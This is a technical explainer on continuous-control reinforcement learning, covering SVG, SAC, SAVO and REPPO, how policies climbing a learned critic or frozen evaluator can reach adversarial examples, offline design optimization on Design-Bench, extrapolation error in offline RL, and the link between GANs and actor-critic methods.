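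"Learning Continuous Control Policies by Stochastic Value Gradients" describes a family of algorithms, called SVG, that differ in how many steps they differentiate through a learned model of the environment before using a critic. SVG(∞) differentiates through the model along the entire trajectory and has no critic. SVG(1) differentiates through the model for one step, then uses the gradient of a critic that estimates the value of states. SVG(0) needs no model because its critic evaluates actions directly. Lillicrap and colleagues call the deterministic policy gradient the noiseless limit of SVG(0).

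SVG(∞) and SVG(1) use the learned model only for derivatives. They infer the noise values that would have produced an observed trajectory and compute the derivatives along it, so the model's prediction errors don't accumulate. According to Heess and colleagues, which variant works better depends on whether the model or the value function is easier to learn.

SVG(0) maximizes return alone, which tends to remove the policy's randomness. The arm's single-step reward curves downward, so the average gradient with respect to the policy's spread is negative (−0.008 at a spread of 0.4), and training narrows the spread. A narrow policy explores little and, as the ripple example showed, averages out less of the error in the critic's slope. A common remedy is to add a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random the policy is. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*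 (2019) adds this bonus to SVG(0)'s actor objective to create a baseline for its experiments.

### One training step of SAC

In SAC (soft actor-critic), the policy maximizes the sum of rewards plus an entropy bonus, which is α times the policy's entropy in every state it visits. The coefficient α is called the temperature. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou et al., 2018) describes the version that tunes the temperature automatically.

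The actor outputs a mean m and a standard deviation d for each action coordinate. It draws Gaussian noise ε and computes

a = tanh(m + dε)

The tanh function maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, and software then scales the result to the motor's limits. With m = 0.5, d = 0.3 and ε = 1, the action is tanh(0.8) = 0.66, or 3.3 newton-metres on a motor that can produce at most 5.

A training step again begins with a random batch from a replay buffer. SAC has two critics with separate weights, each with a target copy. For each stored transition, the current policy draws a fresh action a′ in the next state, and both critics learn toward the target

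y = r + γ[min(Q₁′, Q₂′) − α log π(a′|s′)]

where Q₁′ and Q₂′ are the target critics' ratings of a′. The logarithm is the entropy bonus: an action that the policy was unlikely to draw raises the target. Taking the lower of two ratings, an idea from TD3, counteracts the tendency of value estimates to come out too high.

Next, the actor draws a new action in each stored state and climbs the slope of min(Q₁, Q₂) − α log π(a|s). For a single action coordinate, this works out as an update to the mean of

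(1 − a²) · ∂Q/∂a − 2αa

The factor 1 − a² comes from differentiating tanh. If the critic's slope at the action above is 0.1 and the temperature is 0.02, the update is 0.056 − 0.027 = 0.029, so the entropy bonus cancels about half of the critic's contribution. Near the limits of the action range, the bonus dominates. At m + dε = 3, where the action is 0.995, the critic's slope would have to exceed 4 to increase the mean any further. The update to d is ε times the expression above, plus α/d, which always widens the distribution.

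Haarnoja and colleagues chose the pathwise estimate for this update because of its lower variance.

At the end of the step, SAC raises the temperature if the policy's entropy is below a target and lowers it if the entropy is above the target. It then moves the target networks 0.5% of the way toward the current critics.

SAC's actor update can also be seen as reducing the KL divergence between the policy and a distribution whose density is proportional to exp(Q/α), where α is the temperature. If the policy matched this distribution exactly, then at a temperature of 0.02, a critic that overrated an action by 0.04 would multiply that action's probability density by e², or about 7. A higher temperature would weaken this effect but make the policy more random.

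In Haarnoja and colleagues' tests, with five runs per algorithm, SAC learned to control a simulated four-legged ant and two simulated humanoids, while DDPG made no progress on any of the three. A real four-legged robot also learned to walk in about two hours using SAC. Haarnoja and colleagues describe DDPG as extremely difficult to stabilize, whereas Lillicrap and colleagues had called it robust on more than 20 tasks. DDPG's results on the harder tasks, and the large differences between Lillicrap and colleagues' own runs, favour Haarnoja and colleagues' description.

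Haarnoja and colleagues use the lower of the two critics' estimates in SAC's actor update as well, but the pseudocode in Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* averages them. *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026) applies SAC to an underwater vehicle that follows pipelines, using a shorter planning horizon than usual and a minimum temperature that keeps the entropy bonus from vanishing.

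### Actors that stop on the wrong peak

Gradient ascent leads to the nearest peak in the critic's estimates, which may have several. In the ripple example, the policy stopped at a peak created by an error in the evaluator. The task itself can also create peaks, for instance when two ranges of torque work but every torque between them fails.

Jain, Kosaka and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Suboptimality of Deterministic Policy Gradients in Complex Q-Functions*, built tasks of this kind from standard simulated robots. In the restricted versions of a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker, only actions inside randomly placed spheres have their normal effect, and any other action produces zero torque. In two pendulum tasks, an invalid action pushes the cart to the left. They also used recommender systems with 10,000 items and a maze where the agent chooses among 50 tools. In these tasks,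 the actor outputs a point in a continuous space and the system executes the nearest real option, which makes the critic's landscape jagged.

Their remedy, SAVO, trains several actors in sequence. The first follows the critic's gradient as usual and outputs an action. For the second, the algorithm raises every critic value below that action's value to match it, which flattens the lower peaks. The flattened regions have no gradient, so a network learns a smoothed version of the new surface, and the second actor follows that network's gradient. Each later actor is trained the same way, with the best action so far setting the minimum value. The agent then takes whichever action the original critic rates highest.

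Across seven tasks with ten runs each, SAVO consistently beat a single TD3 actor, an ensemble of actors, random sampling around one actor's output and an evolutionary search. On one simulated robot, adding actors raised the return from about 1,108 to 3,517, increased memory use by a tenth and doubled the time needed to choose an action.

In the most direct test of whether the actor was the problem, Jain and colleagues trained an agent with three actors until it performed well, then removed two of them. Performance dropped significantly even though the critic was well trained, because the remaining actor could not find the actions that the critic rated highest. Resetting networks during training did not help an agent with a single actor either. SAC did better than TD3 but worse than SAVO, so randomness in the policy only partly solved the problem.

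Jain and colleagues designed the restricted tasks to have many peaks. On the unrestricted versions, a single actor did as well as SAVO. But SAVO learned from fewer trials than TD3 on three tasks with a simulated hand (opening a door, hammering a nail and turning a pen). This is the best evidence that the problem also arises without such restrictions.

A trapped actor exploits its critic too little, because it has failed to find the actions the critic rates highest. In these tasks, finding higher-rated actions also brought higher real returns, so the critics' high ratings were mostly right. If a critic had false peaks, a more thorough search would be more likely to find them. TD3 adds noise to the actions in the critic's targets so that the actor cannot exploit narrow errors. Jain and colleagues left this noise out of SAVO, and SAVO's performance depended heavily on that choice, because the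 noise also blurs narrow peaks that are real.

### Pathwise training on fresh data

Partly because DDPG and SAC reuse old data, their critics can be trained on actions far from those the current policy would take. REPPO, which Voelcker and colleagues introduced, trains its critic only on trials by the latest policy, as PPO does, but still updates the actor along the critic's gradient.

REPPO needs no replay buffer, target network or second critic. It computes the critic targets once for each batch of new data, using several steps of measured reward followed by a critic prediction. It trains the critic with a classification-style loss, which proved crucial in an ablation.

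The actor's update resembles SAC's but limits how far the policy may move from the one that collected the data. Below the limit, the actor follows the critic's slope and the entropy bonus. In any state where the estimated KL divergence exceeds the limit, the update leaves out the critic and only pulls the policy back. Voelcker and colleagues justify the limit by arguing that the critic is accurate only on the data that the previous policy covered. With the limit, the actor may still use the critic's slopes at untried actions, but only close to actions that the robot did try.

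Voelcker and colleagues tested REPPO on 23 simulated control tasks from MuJoCo Playground and 8 manipulation tasks from ManiSkill, with 20 runs per task and the same settings throughout. On the MuJoCo Playground tasks, REPPO clearly outperformed PPO and roughly matched FastTD3, a fast version of TD3 whose default buffer holds about 10 million transitions. In a timing comparison, REPPO and PPO both converged on most tasks in 600 to 800 seconds, but REPPO's normalized returns were about 33% higher. About four in five REPPO runs reached 90% of the top score and never fell below that level again, roughly 40 percentage points more than with PPO. The ManiSkill results also favoured REPPO, though with wide uncertainty around the mean.

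Some of REPPO's advantage comes from having a good critic that can rate new actions, whether or not the actor uses the critic's slope. In one ablation, Voelcker and colleagues kept REPPO's critic but used its ratings only to weight sampled actions, which makes the update a score-function one. This version also improved strongly on PPO's clipped objective.

### Policies that generate actions in several steps

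A Gaussian policy has a single peak, so it can't give equal weight to two good torques without also sampling the bad ones between them. More flexible policies use methods from image generation. A diffusion policy refines noise into an action, while a flow policy moves the noise along a learned velocity field.

In either case, the critic's gradient can pass back through all the steps, as in reward backpropagation for images. The gradient can grow or shrink sharply, as in long simulations, and the computation must store or recompute every step.

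SAC also requires the probability density of the final action to compute its entropy bonus. Haarnoja and colleagues point out that their method works with any policy whose density is computable, including normalizing flows, which transform noise through invertible layers. That density is hard to compute for a diffusion policy.

One way to shorten the gradient's path is to train a second, single-step actor to imitate the multi-step policy and pass the critic's gradient through that actor alone. If the multi-step policy has learned from recorded behaviour, the imitation term also keeps the actor near actions in the critic's training data. For diffusion policies, Voelcker and colleagues suggest replacing the critic's gradient with a score-function update that uses the critic's value estimates, as in their ablation.

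## When does climbing a learned evaluator produce adversarial examples?

Climbing a learned evaluator produces adversarial examples when the evaluator's gradient is wrong along the way and nobody measures the real score of the inputs the climb reaches. Both conditions hold in an attack on an image classifier. When a policy trains through a critic or reward model, the outcome depends on how freely the policy can move and whether new data keep arriving.

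### An attack and a policy update

*Efficient and Insidious Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Casper, 2021) describes an attack as ordinary training with the roles of data and weights exchanged. Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors on fixed images, while an attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts one image's pixels to cause an error.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network assign it a chosen wrong label. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, changes of about 0.06 per pixel reduced a network's accuracy to 0%. The direction of the change mattered far more than its size, since accuracy was still 51% under random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which made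 the digits hardly readable.

A pathwise update uses the same kind of gradient. Suppose an attacker could alter an action a directly to raise a critic's output Q. One step of size η would change the action by

η ∇ₐQ

A deterministic policy changes its weights instead. After an update on a single state, its action in that state changes by approximately

η J Jᵀ ∇ₐQ

where J is the matrix of the action's derivatives with respect to the weights. If each action coordinate had a weight of its own, J Jᵀ would be the identity matrix and the two changes would be the same. In a real network, J Jᵀ turns the change toward actions that the weights can easily produce, but a small enough step still doesn't lower the critic's output for that state.

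Some attacks on reinforcement learning agents also use a critic. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017) added small disturbances to the observations of a trained DDPG agent, choosing those that led the actor to actions with low critic values. They assumed that the critic was nearly correct and used it to make the policy err, whereas the problem when a policy climbs its own critic is errors in the critic.

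### Many small slopes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to explain how small input changes can have a large effect on the output. If the model has n inputs and the average magnitude of its slopes is m, changing every input by ε in the direction that raises the output raises it by εmn.

An evaluator might have 10,000 inputs, such as the pixels of a 100-by-100 grey image, and a slope of 0.01 or −0.01 with respect to each. Changing every input by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score adds 0.0001 per input, or 1.0 in total. If the directions are random instead, gains and losses mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by √10,000 × 0.0001 = 0.01. The first change has 100 times the effect, although each pixel changes by the same amount in both cases.

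If all the slopes are equal, this ratio is the square root of the number of inputs. It would be 5 for a humanoid robot with 25 joints and 1 for the single-joint arm, so the build-up of small slopes is a much greater danger for image generators than for robot controllers.

A large rise in the score is an error only to the extent that quality doesn't rise with it. Suppose quality depends on only 100 of the 10,000 pixels. The evaluator's slopes are correct for those 100, but its slopes for the other 9,900 should be zero. The aligned change still raises the score by 1.0 but raises quality by only 0.01, an error of 0.99. Random changes of the same size would produce an error of only about 0.01, so a test on randomly altered images would make the evaluator look about 100 times more accurate than it is along its own gradient.

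Goodfellow and colleagues used the linear argument to design an attack, the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel by the same amount in whichever direction raises the classifier's loss. One of their networks misclassified 89.4% of MNIST digits altered with a step of 0.25. Training on such examples cut this error rate to 17.9%, but training on digits with random noise of the same maximum size left it at 86% to 90%. Random noise has zero expected effect along any fixed direction, so it rarely exposes the network to the changes that fool it.

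Real networks are not linear, however. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that a network's output bends significantly more often along a line in the attack direction than along one in a random direction. The sum above is therefore reliable only for small steps. This nonlinearity does little to keep a policy from reaching adversarial examples, because pathwise training takes small steps and recomputes the slope after each one.

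### What holds a policy back

An attacker can choose a separate change for every image, whereas a policy has to act in many states with the same weights. Suppose the true slope with respect to torque is 0.02 in each of 10,000 states, but the critic's slope is too high or too low by 0.1 at random in each. Following the critic separately in each state would move the torque the wrong way in about half of them. A policy with one weight, which adds the same torque in every state, follows the average slope, which is typically off by only 0.001.

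This averaging works only if the errors differ between states. If the critic's slope is 0.1 too high everywhere, averaging doesn't reduce the error. Larger policy networks can also respond differently to each state, so sharing weights protects them less.

A policy can end up in a worse position than an altered image because it can move farther from where it started. Attackers keep their changes to an image small so that its correct label stays the same, but an ordinary pathwise update has no such limit. In the earlier example, following a linear critic took the arm from familiar torques to 5 newton-metres. The motor's limits would eventually stop the climb, and a limit on policy changes, such as REPPO's, can restrain it sooner.

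Online learning also corrects the critic, because the arm tries the overrated torques and the critic learns from the results. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) points out that overestimation may even help here, because it draws the policy toward uncertain actions, which produces the data needed to correct the critic.

| Setting | What the gradient changes | What limits the climb | Are there new measurements? |
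|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on a classifier | One image | The permitted size of the change | No |
| Design search on fixed data | One design | The number of steps | Only after the search |
| Policy trained through a frozen reward model | Weights shared across inputs | Shared weights, and a KL penalty if engineers add one | No |
| Actor and critic trained on fixed data | Weights shared across states | Shared weights and action limits | No |
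| Actor and critic trained online | Weights shared across states | Shared weights and action limits | Yes, for the actions the agent tries |

Freezing the evaluator or fixing the data removes the correction but leaves the other protections in place. A frozen reward model, such as one used to train an image generator, keeps the errors it started with. The errors of a critic trained on fixed data can grow, because the critic keeps updating toward targets that contain its own predictions.

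### Designs that fool a frozen model

Offline design optimization is the closest real task to an adversarial attack. Engineers have measured scores for a fixed set of past designs, such as molecules or robot bodies, and want a better design without further experiments. The simplest method fits a neural network to the scores, freezes it and climbs its gradient with respect to the design. No policy is involved, so there are no shared policy weights to protect against adversarial examples.

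*Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) argues that this search easily finds designs that "fool" the network into predicting a high score. *Design-Bench* (Trabucco, Geng and colleagues, 2022) tested gradient ascent on eight tasks, starting from the 128 highest-scoring designs in each dataset and running for 200 steps. A simulator, a table of measurements or a separate model then supplied the "true" scores of the 128 final designs. The table below gives the best of these scores, averaged over eight runs, with conservative objective models (explained below) for comparison.

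| Task | What the search designs | Best in the data | Gradient ascent | Conservative model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF Bind 8 | DNA sequence, 8 letters | 0.439 | 0.977 | 0.973 |
| TF Bind 10 | DNA sequence, 10 letters | 0.467 | 0.657 | 0.730 |
| ChEMBL | Molecule | 0.605 | 0.307 | 0.633 |
| NAS | Structure of an image classifier | 0.436 | 0.433 | 0.459 |
| Superconductor | Chemical formula, 86 numbers | 0.400 | 0.518 | 0.439 |
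| Ant | Four-legged robot's body, 60 numbers | 0.565 | 0.293 | 0.944 |
| D'Kitty | Four-legged robot's body, 56 numbers | 0.884 | 0.874 | 0.949 |
| Hopper | Robot controller's 5,126 weights | 1.000 | 1.035 | 2.056 |

Ant is the clearest failure. The search began with a design that scored 0.565 and ended with no design above about 0.29, so following the model's gradient made good designs worse. Climbing the lowest prediction of five separately trained networks raised the result to 0.479, still below the starting point. The networks evidently shared some errors, much as Szegedy and colleagues had found that an image altered to fool one classifier often fools another. REINFORCE, which used only the values of learned models, reached just 0.266, so this failure can also occur without the pathwise gradient.

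Yet gradient ascent improved on the data in four of the eight tasks. In TF Bind 8, the dataset contains about half of all possible sequences, so the search can't go far from a measured one. The Superconductor result is less certain because its "true" score comes from another learned model, a random forest. That model had more training data and ranks unseen materials well, but its scores for unusual ones may be wrong.

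Reporting the best of 128 designs also hides many failures. In the 2021 experiments, Trabucco and colleagues reported the median too, which for gradient ascent was 0.134 on Ant and 0.092 on Hopper, where the best recorded controller scores 1. An engineer who could build only one design would usually have got a much worse result than by reusing an old one.

They also measured the true score after every step of ascent. Plain gradient ascent reached good designs if it stopped after a well-chosen number of steps, but further steps soon made the designs worse. This is over-optimization, and it cannot be detected from the predicted score. One way to choose a stopping point without new measurements, described in the review *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2025), is to train a classifier to distinguish the recorded designs from the search's designs and stop while the two are still hard to tell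 apart.

### Training the model to be pessimistic

Conservative objective models address the problem by lowering the network's predictions where a search would go. Each training step has three parts:

1. The algorithm takes a recorded design and climbs the current network's gradient for 50 steps to find a design that the network may overrate.
2. It fits the network to the recorded scores as usual.
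3. It also adjusts the network to lower its prediction for the new design and raise its predictions for recorded ones.

In symbols, where f̂ is the network and y the recorded score, training minimizes

½ E[(f̂(x) − y)²] + α(E[f̂(x′)] − E[f̂(x)])

Here x is a recorded design, x′ is the design reached after a 50-step climb, and α sets the degree of pessimism. After training, the search starts from the best recorded design and also takes 50 steps, so it stays roughly within the region where training lowered the predictions. The method resembles the adversarial training that Goodfellow and colleagues used for classifiers.

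The robot arm example shows why α matters. Suppose the recorded torques are spread evenly between 1 and 2.5, the critic is a straight line and the climb ends at 5. The ordinary fit has a slope of 0.025, and minimizing the expression above changes it to 0.025 − 17.3α. With α = 0.001, the slope falls to 0.008, so the line still rises but overrates high torques less. With α = 0.002, the slope becomes −0.010 and the search moves away from the true optimum at 3. A neural network can fit a curve, but too much pessimism still keeps the search close to the data. Trabucco and colleagues therefore set a limit on the gap between the two average predictions and let training adjust α to meet it.

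They prove that, with a large enough α and under simplifying assumptions about the network, the average prediction at the ends of the climbs doesn't exceed the average true score there. The guarantee covers only averages within the range of the training climbs, so individual designs can still be overrated.

The conservative model beat the best recorded design on all eight tasks in the table, but its median design did not always do so. In the 2021 experiments, the median score was 0.519 on Ant and 0.375 on Hopper, both below the best in the data but far above the medians for plain ascent.

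*Incorporating Surrogate Gradient Norm to Improve Offline Optimization Techniques* (2025) criticizes such methods for finding the unfamiliar designs with a single search procedure, which may miss much of the region where the model is wrong. Making the model smoother is a common defence for classifiers, because a tiny change to a picture doesn't alter what it shows, so a classifier that reacts sharply must be wrong. But on D'Kitty, slightly turning one leg can sharply reduce the real score, and a smooth model would miss this.

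### Results from 2025 and 2026

*On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Lyu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared seven methods from 2024 to 2026 on five of the Design-Bench tasks. The best result on Ant was 0.958, only slightly above the conservative model's 0.944 in 2022. None of the methods exceeded 0.514 on Superconductor, where plain gradient ascent had scored 0.518. These scores come from separate experiments and the differences are within the variation between runs, but they show that sophisticated protection against adversarial examples doesn't always improve on plain gradient ascent.

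Another exception is the design of regulatory DNA, which controls how active genes are. *Regulatory DNA sequence Design with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that gradient ascent on a learned model performed well, although the researchers had expected it to produce adversarial examples. The learned model did not fully match the separate model that supplied the final scores, so an accurate evaluator can't fully explain the result. The researchers suggest that the distribution of these sequences or the way they divided the data may be responsible, but they leave the question open.

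Lyu and colleagues link the risk to distance from the training data. They argue that an optimizer mainly needs the model to rank good designs above bad ones, and they derive an upper bound on ranking errors that grows as the best designs lie further from that data. When they trained models on the worst 60% of points from a standard two-dimensional function, ranking errors increased as the comparison included points further from the training data, even for the method they designed to reduce such errors.

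From this they conclude that no offline method can avoid over-optimistic extrapolation when the best designs are too far away. Their formula is an upper limit on the error, so it doesn't prove that the error must be large. Still, the arm illustrates the difficulty, because measurements at torques between 1 and 2.5 fit both a reward that peaks at 3 and one that keeps rising, and no analysis of them can rule out either without further assumptions.

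In *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) ask where a model has to be accurate. They begin with earlier proofs that accuracy on average is not enough to find a minimum, even for convex functions, which have a single valley and are easy to minimize when their values are available. For some families of convex functions with values between 0 and 1, a modest number of samples is enough to train a model that predicts well at nearly all points. Yet no algorithm can guarantee a result within about 0.5 of the minimum unless the number of samples grows faster than any polynomial in the number of input variables. This is because the location of the minimum depends on details that the samples almost never reveal.

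They then prove that accuracy along the optimizer's path is sufficient in several settings. For gradient descent on a convex function, the model's gradient has to be close to the true one at every point the search visits, but its predicted values can be wrong. To see why, suppose the search for a single peak stops where the model's slope is zero, and the slope error there is at most ζ. The true slope is then also at most ζ, so the shortfall from the best score is at most ζ times the distance to the peak. In the earlier ripple example, this limit is 0.46, about twice the actual shortfall.

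This condition is hard to check in advance because the path depends on the learned model and the true gradient along it is unknown. Low error on held-out data doesn't establish that it holds, because those data come from the old designs and not from the search.

### Extrapolation error in offline reinforcement learning

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy from recorded trials without letting it act. In this setting, a critic can assign unrealistic values to unfamiliar actions, which Fujimoto and colleagues call extrapolation error. As in DDPG, these values enter the critic's targets, so the errors spread to its values for recorded actions.

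Even small errors in a critic can accumulate. Suppose the discount is 0.99 and, at every step, the critic rates the policy's next action 0.01 too high relative to the recorded one. The recorded actions' values are then inflated by δ, where δ = 0.99(δ + 0.01). This gives δ = 0.99, which is 99 times the error at each step. A reward model that scores single outputs doesn't accumulate errors this way because its training targets don't include its own estimates.

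Extrapolation errors can be negative as well as positive, but an actor that seeks high values selects the positive ones. Fujimoto and colleagues tested this with DDPG on a simulated one-legged hopper, training a new agent from three kinds of data:

- **Varied data.** A DDPG agent acted for a million steps with a lot of random noise, so the data covered many states and actions.
- **Shared data.** One DDPG agent acted with a little noise while a second learned at the same time from exactly the same records.
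- **Expert data.** A fully trained DDPG agent supplied a million steps of good behaviour.

In all three tests the new agent performed much worse than the agent that had collected the data, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged. With expert data, it soon switched from the expert's actions to others whose value its critic overestimated.

The shared-data test is the most informative. Both agents used the same algorithm, kind of gradient and data, yet the agent that didn't act did worse in every trial. Its value estimates diverged, while the acting agent's remained stable. Only the acting agent's choices determined what entered the data. When its critic overrated an action, it would tend to try that action and record the result, whereas the other agent couldn't try the actions its own critic overrated.

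Their remedy, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), keeps the policy close to recorded actions. A generative model proposes actions similar to those in the data, a second network adjusts each proposal within a fixed range, and the agent takes the action that the critic rates highest. The second network still trains along the critic's gradient, as in DDPG, but the fixed range limits how far it can move each proposed action. In their experiments, which also included noisy demonstrations, BCQ was the only method to match or beat the data-collecting policy on every task.

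The same experiments show that extrapolation error doesn't require a pathwise gradient. DQN, which picks the highest-rated action from a finite list instead of following a gradient to it, also had unstable value estimates when the researchers discretized the hopper's actions. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found a similar weakness on Atari games, where the actions are button presses. Trained on data from a single policy, existing methods did worse than both that policy and a DQN agent trained online. A discrete version of BCQ, which restricts the choice to actions that are likely in the data, outperformed the existing methods.

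## Are actor-critic methods and generative adversarial networks the same game?

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator with gradients passed back through a discriminator that is still learning, much as DDPG trains an actor through a critic. But the objectives differ. The critic learns from rewards that the actor can raise, so both networks can do well at once. The discriminator learns to give the generator's output low ratings, so it does worst when the generator succeeds.

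### How a GAN trains

A GAN learns to produce new examples of some kind of data, such as photographs of faces. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the method. A generator G turns random noise z into an image G(z). A discriminator D takes an image and outputs the probability that it is real rather than generated. The discriminator minimizes the usual loss for a two-way classifier, where x is a real image:

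−E[log D(x)] − E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

In the original game, the generator minimizes E[log(1 − D(G(z)))], which increases the discriminator's loss. This works poorly early in training, when the discriminator easily recognizes generated images. When D(G(z)) = 0.01, the slope of the generator's loss with respect to the discriminator's log-odds, log(D/(1 − D)), has a magnitude of only 0.01. In practice, the generator therefore minimizes −E[log D(G(z))], which has a slope of magnitude 0.99 at the same point.

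The gradient for the generator's weights θ then follows from the chain rule:

∇ log D(G(z)) = ∇G(z) · ∇ₓD(x)/D(x), evaluated at x = G(z)

Apart from the division by D, this gradient has the form of the deterministic policy gradient, with the image as the action and the discriminator as the critic. The estimate is pathwise because the noise enters as an input. Training alternates between updating the discriminator and updating the generator, with the other network's weights held fixed each time.

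For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator is

D(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

where p_data and p_g are the densities of real and generated images. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that a generator trained against this discriminator minimizes the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions. It reaches zero only when they match, and D is then ½ everywhere. They also proved that training converges if it can adjust the distributions directly. As *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) points out, this proof doesn't carry over to deep networks, because their updates change weights instead.

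The slope of an optimal discriminator depends on the generator as well as the real data. Suppose the real data are a skilled operator's torques, with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, and the generator's torques have a mean of 2 and the same standard deviation. The optimal discriminator's log-odds are x − 2.5, which increase without limit as torque rises. If training froze this discriminator, the generator's mean would move past 3 and keep rising. If the discriminator instead returns to its optimum after every generator update, the slope of its log-odds is always 3 minus the generator's mean. The slope is zero when that mean reaches 3 and negative above 3, which pushes the generator back down.

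### An actor that cannot affect its reward

*Connecting Generative Adversarial Networks and Actor-Critic Methods* (Pfau and Vinyals, 2016) describes an environment in which actor-critic training becomes a GAN. The actor's action sets every pixel of an image. The environment then randomly shows either that image or a real one, and the reward is 1 for a real image and 0 for the actor's. Nothing carries over to the next round, so the critic only has to predict the immediate reward.

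A few adjustments make the match exact. The actor must not see the environment's state, or it could copy the real image. The critic uses the classifier loss above instead of squared error, and the gradient passed to the actor includes a matching scale factor. When the environment shows a real image, the critic passes back a gradient of zero, because the actor did not generate that image.

| Part | GAN | DDPG |
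|---|---|---|
| Network that acts | Generator | Actor |
| Its input | Noise | State |
| Its output | Image | Action |
| Learned evaluator | Discriminator | Critic |
| What the evaluator learns from | Labels: 1 for real, 0 for generated | Measured rewards, plus an estimate for the next state |
| What trains the acting network | The discriminator's slope with respect to the image | The critic's slope with respect to the action |
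| Effect of a better output on the real reward | None | The reward rises |
| Ideal end of training | Generated data match real data | The best policy, with an accurate critic |

The true policy gradient in this environment is always zero, because a random choice decides the reward and every policy earns 0.5 on average. The critic still has a nonzero gradient because it learns that real images go with a reward. Pfau and Vinyals trace the adversarial behaviour to this gap between correlation and cause. The actor moves toward images that the critic rates highly, but its reward doesn't rise, and the critic soon lowers its ratings for such images.

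In the torque example, the first discriminator rates a torque of 3.5 at 0.73, which is accurate because 73% of the torques near 3.5 in an equal mix of real and generated ones are real. But if the generator moves its mean to 3.5, such torques become more common among the generated ones, and the best discriminator's rating for 3.5 falls to 0.47. So the first rating, though correct for the original data, was a wrong forecast of what the move would achieve.

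### Only one of the games is zero-sum

Like a critic, the discriminator is therefore trained to predict accurately, and its loss has no special term for opposing the generator. The opposition comes from the labels, because a generated image is labeled 0 however good it is, whereas a robot arm gets a higher reward for a better torque.

In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. The original GAN fits this definition. The practical version is not strictly zero-sum, because the generator's loss is no longer the negative of the discriminator's, but the two networks are still trained to change the ratings of generated images in opposite directions. When the generator succeeds completely, even the best discriminator has a loss of log 4, the same as guessing. By contrast, an actor can improve without increasing the critic's error. When the arm improves its torque from 2 to 3,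 its reward rises from −0.01 to 0, and a critic that predicts both values correctly has no error before or after the change.

Actor-critic methods resemble GANs while the critic overrates some action, because the actor moves toward that action and measured rewards then lower the critic's rating of it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, this process stops once the critic is accurate, but in a GAN it makes up all of training.

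In both cases the correction depends on fresh labels. The offline agent in the earlier hopper experiments couldn't try the actions its critic overrated, and a frozen discriminator similarly isn't trained on the generator's new images. Goodfellow and colleagues warn against training the generator for too long between discriminator updates, because it may turn many noise values into the same image. Against a frozen discriminator, the generator does best by producing only the highest-rated image.

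### Letting the actor anticipate the critic

GANs and actor-critic methods are both nested optimizations, in which one network is optimized given the other's best response. Ordinary training ignores this nesting by treating the other network as fixed during each update, although it is about to change.

Zheng, Fiez and colleagues (2021), in *Stackelberg Actor-Critic*, model the actor and critic as players in a Stackelberg game, where a leader moves first and a follower responds. If the actor leads, its update includes the effect of its own change on the critic. With J as the critic's average rating of the actor's actions, θ as the actor's weights and w*(θ) as the critic's best weights for that actor, the leader follows

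dJ/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (dw*/dθ) · ∂J/∂w

The first term is the ordinary update and the second is the correction. They illustrate it with a one-step task in which the actor's single weight θ is also its action. The reward is −θ²/5, so the best action is 0, and the critic is a straight line through the origin, Q = wθ. At θ = 0.5, the critic fits the reward of −0.05 exactly with w = −0.1, but its slope is −0.1 while the reward's slope is −0.2. The best w is −θ/5, which changes by −0.2 per unit of θ, so the correction is −0.2 × 0.5 = −0.1. Adding the two terms gives the correct slope of −0.2.

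The correction fixes the slope here because the refitted critic always matches the real reward at the actor's current action, so the predicted value changes exactly as the reward does.

The ordinary update also overshoots in this task. The critic's gradient is proportional to θ², so the critic's weight barely changes when the action is near 0, and the actor keeps moving in the old direction. In Zheng and colleagues' simulation, the actor and critic circled the optimum for a long time before settling, while the Stackelberg version reached it fairly directly. Adding SAC's entropy bonus made the two versions behave similarly.

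They then tested the idea on simulated control tasks, four for each algorithm:

- **A basic actor-critic method with score-function updates.** The Stackelberg version did best on every task when the critic took several steps for each actor step. On a pole-balancing task, it did better with one critic step than the ordinary version did with 80.
- **DDPG.** With the actor as leader, the Stackelberg version clearly beat the ordinary one on all four tasks. With the critic as leader, it did better on all but a two-legged walker.
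- **SAC.** The advantage was much less clear, which fits the effect of the entropy bonus in the small example.

These results show that accounting for the critic's response can speed up learning, but not that it generally corrects the critic's slope. In DDPG, the recorded actions and rewards don't depend on the current actor, so the correction covers only the actor's influence on the critic's targets through the next action. A one-step task has no next action, so the correction would be zero. Computing the correction requires inverting a matrix of the critic's second derivatives, which can be unstable. Zheng and colleagues add a constant to the matrix to stabilize the inversion, but as that constant grows, the update approaches the ordinary one.

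### When the reward is a discriminator

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL; Ho and Ermon, 2016) trains a policy from expert demonstrations, without a measured reward. A discriminator learns to separate the expert's state-action pairs from the policy's, and the policy receives a higher reward for pairs that look like the expert's. Since actions also affect later states, the policy has to maximize the sum of these rewards over time. The discriminator therefore replaces the reward, and the policy still needs an estimate of future rewards, which a critic usually provides. The reward and the critic coincide in Pfau and Vinyals's environment only because each episode lasts one step.

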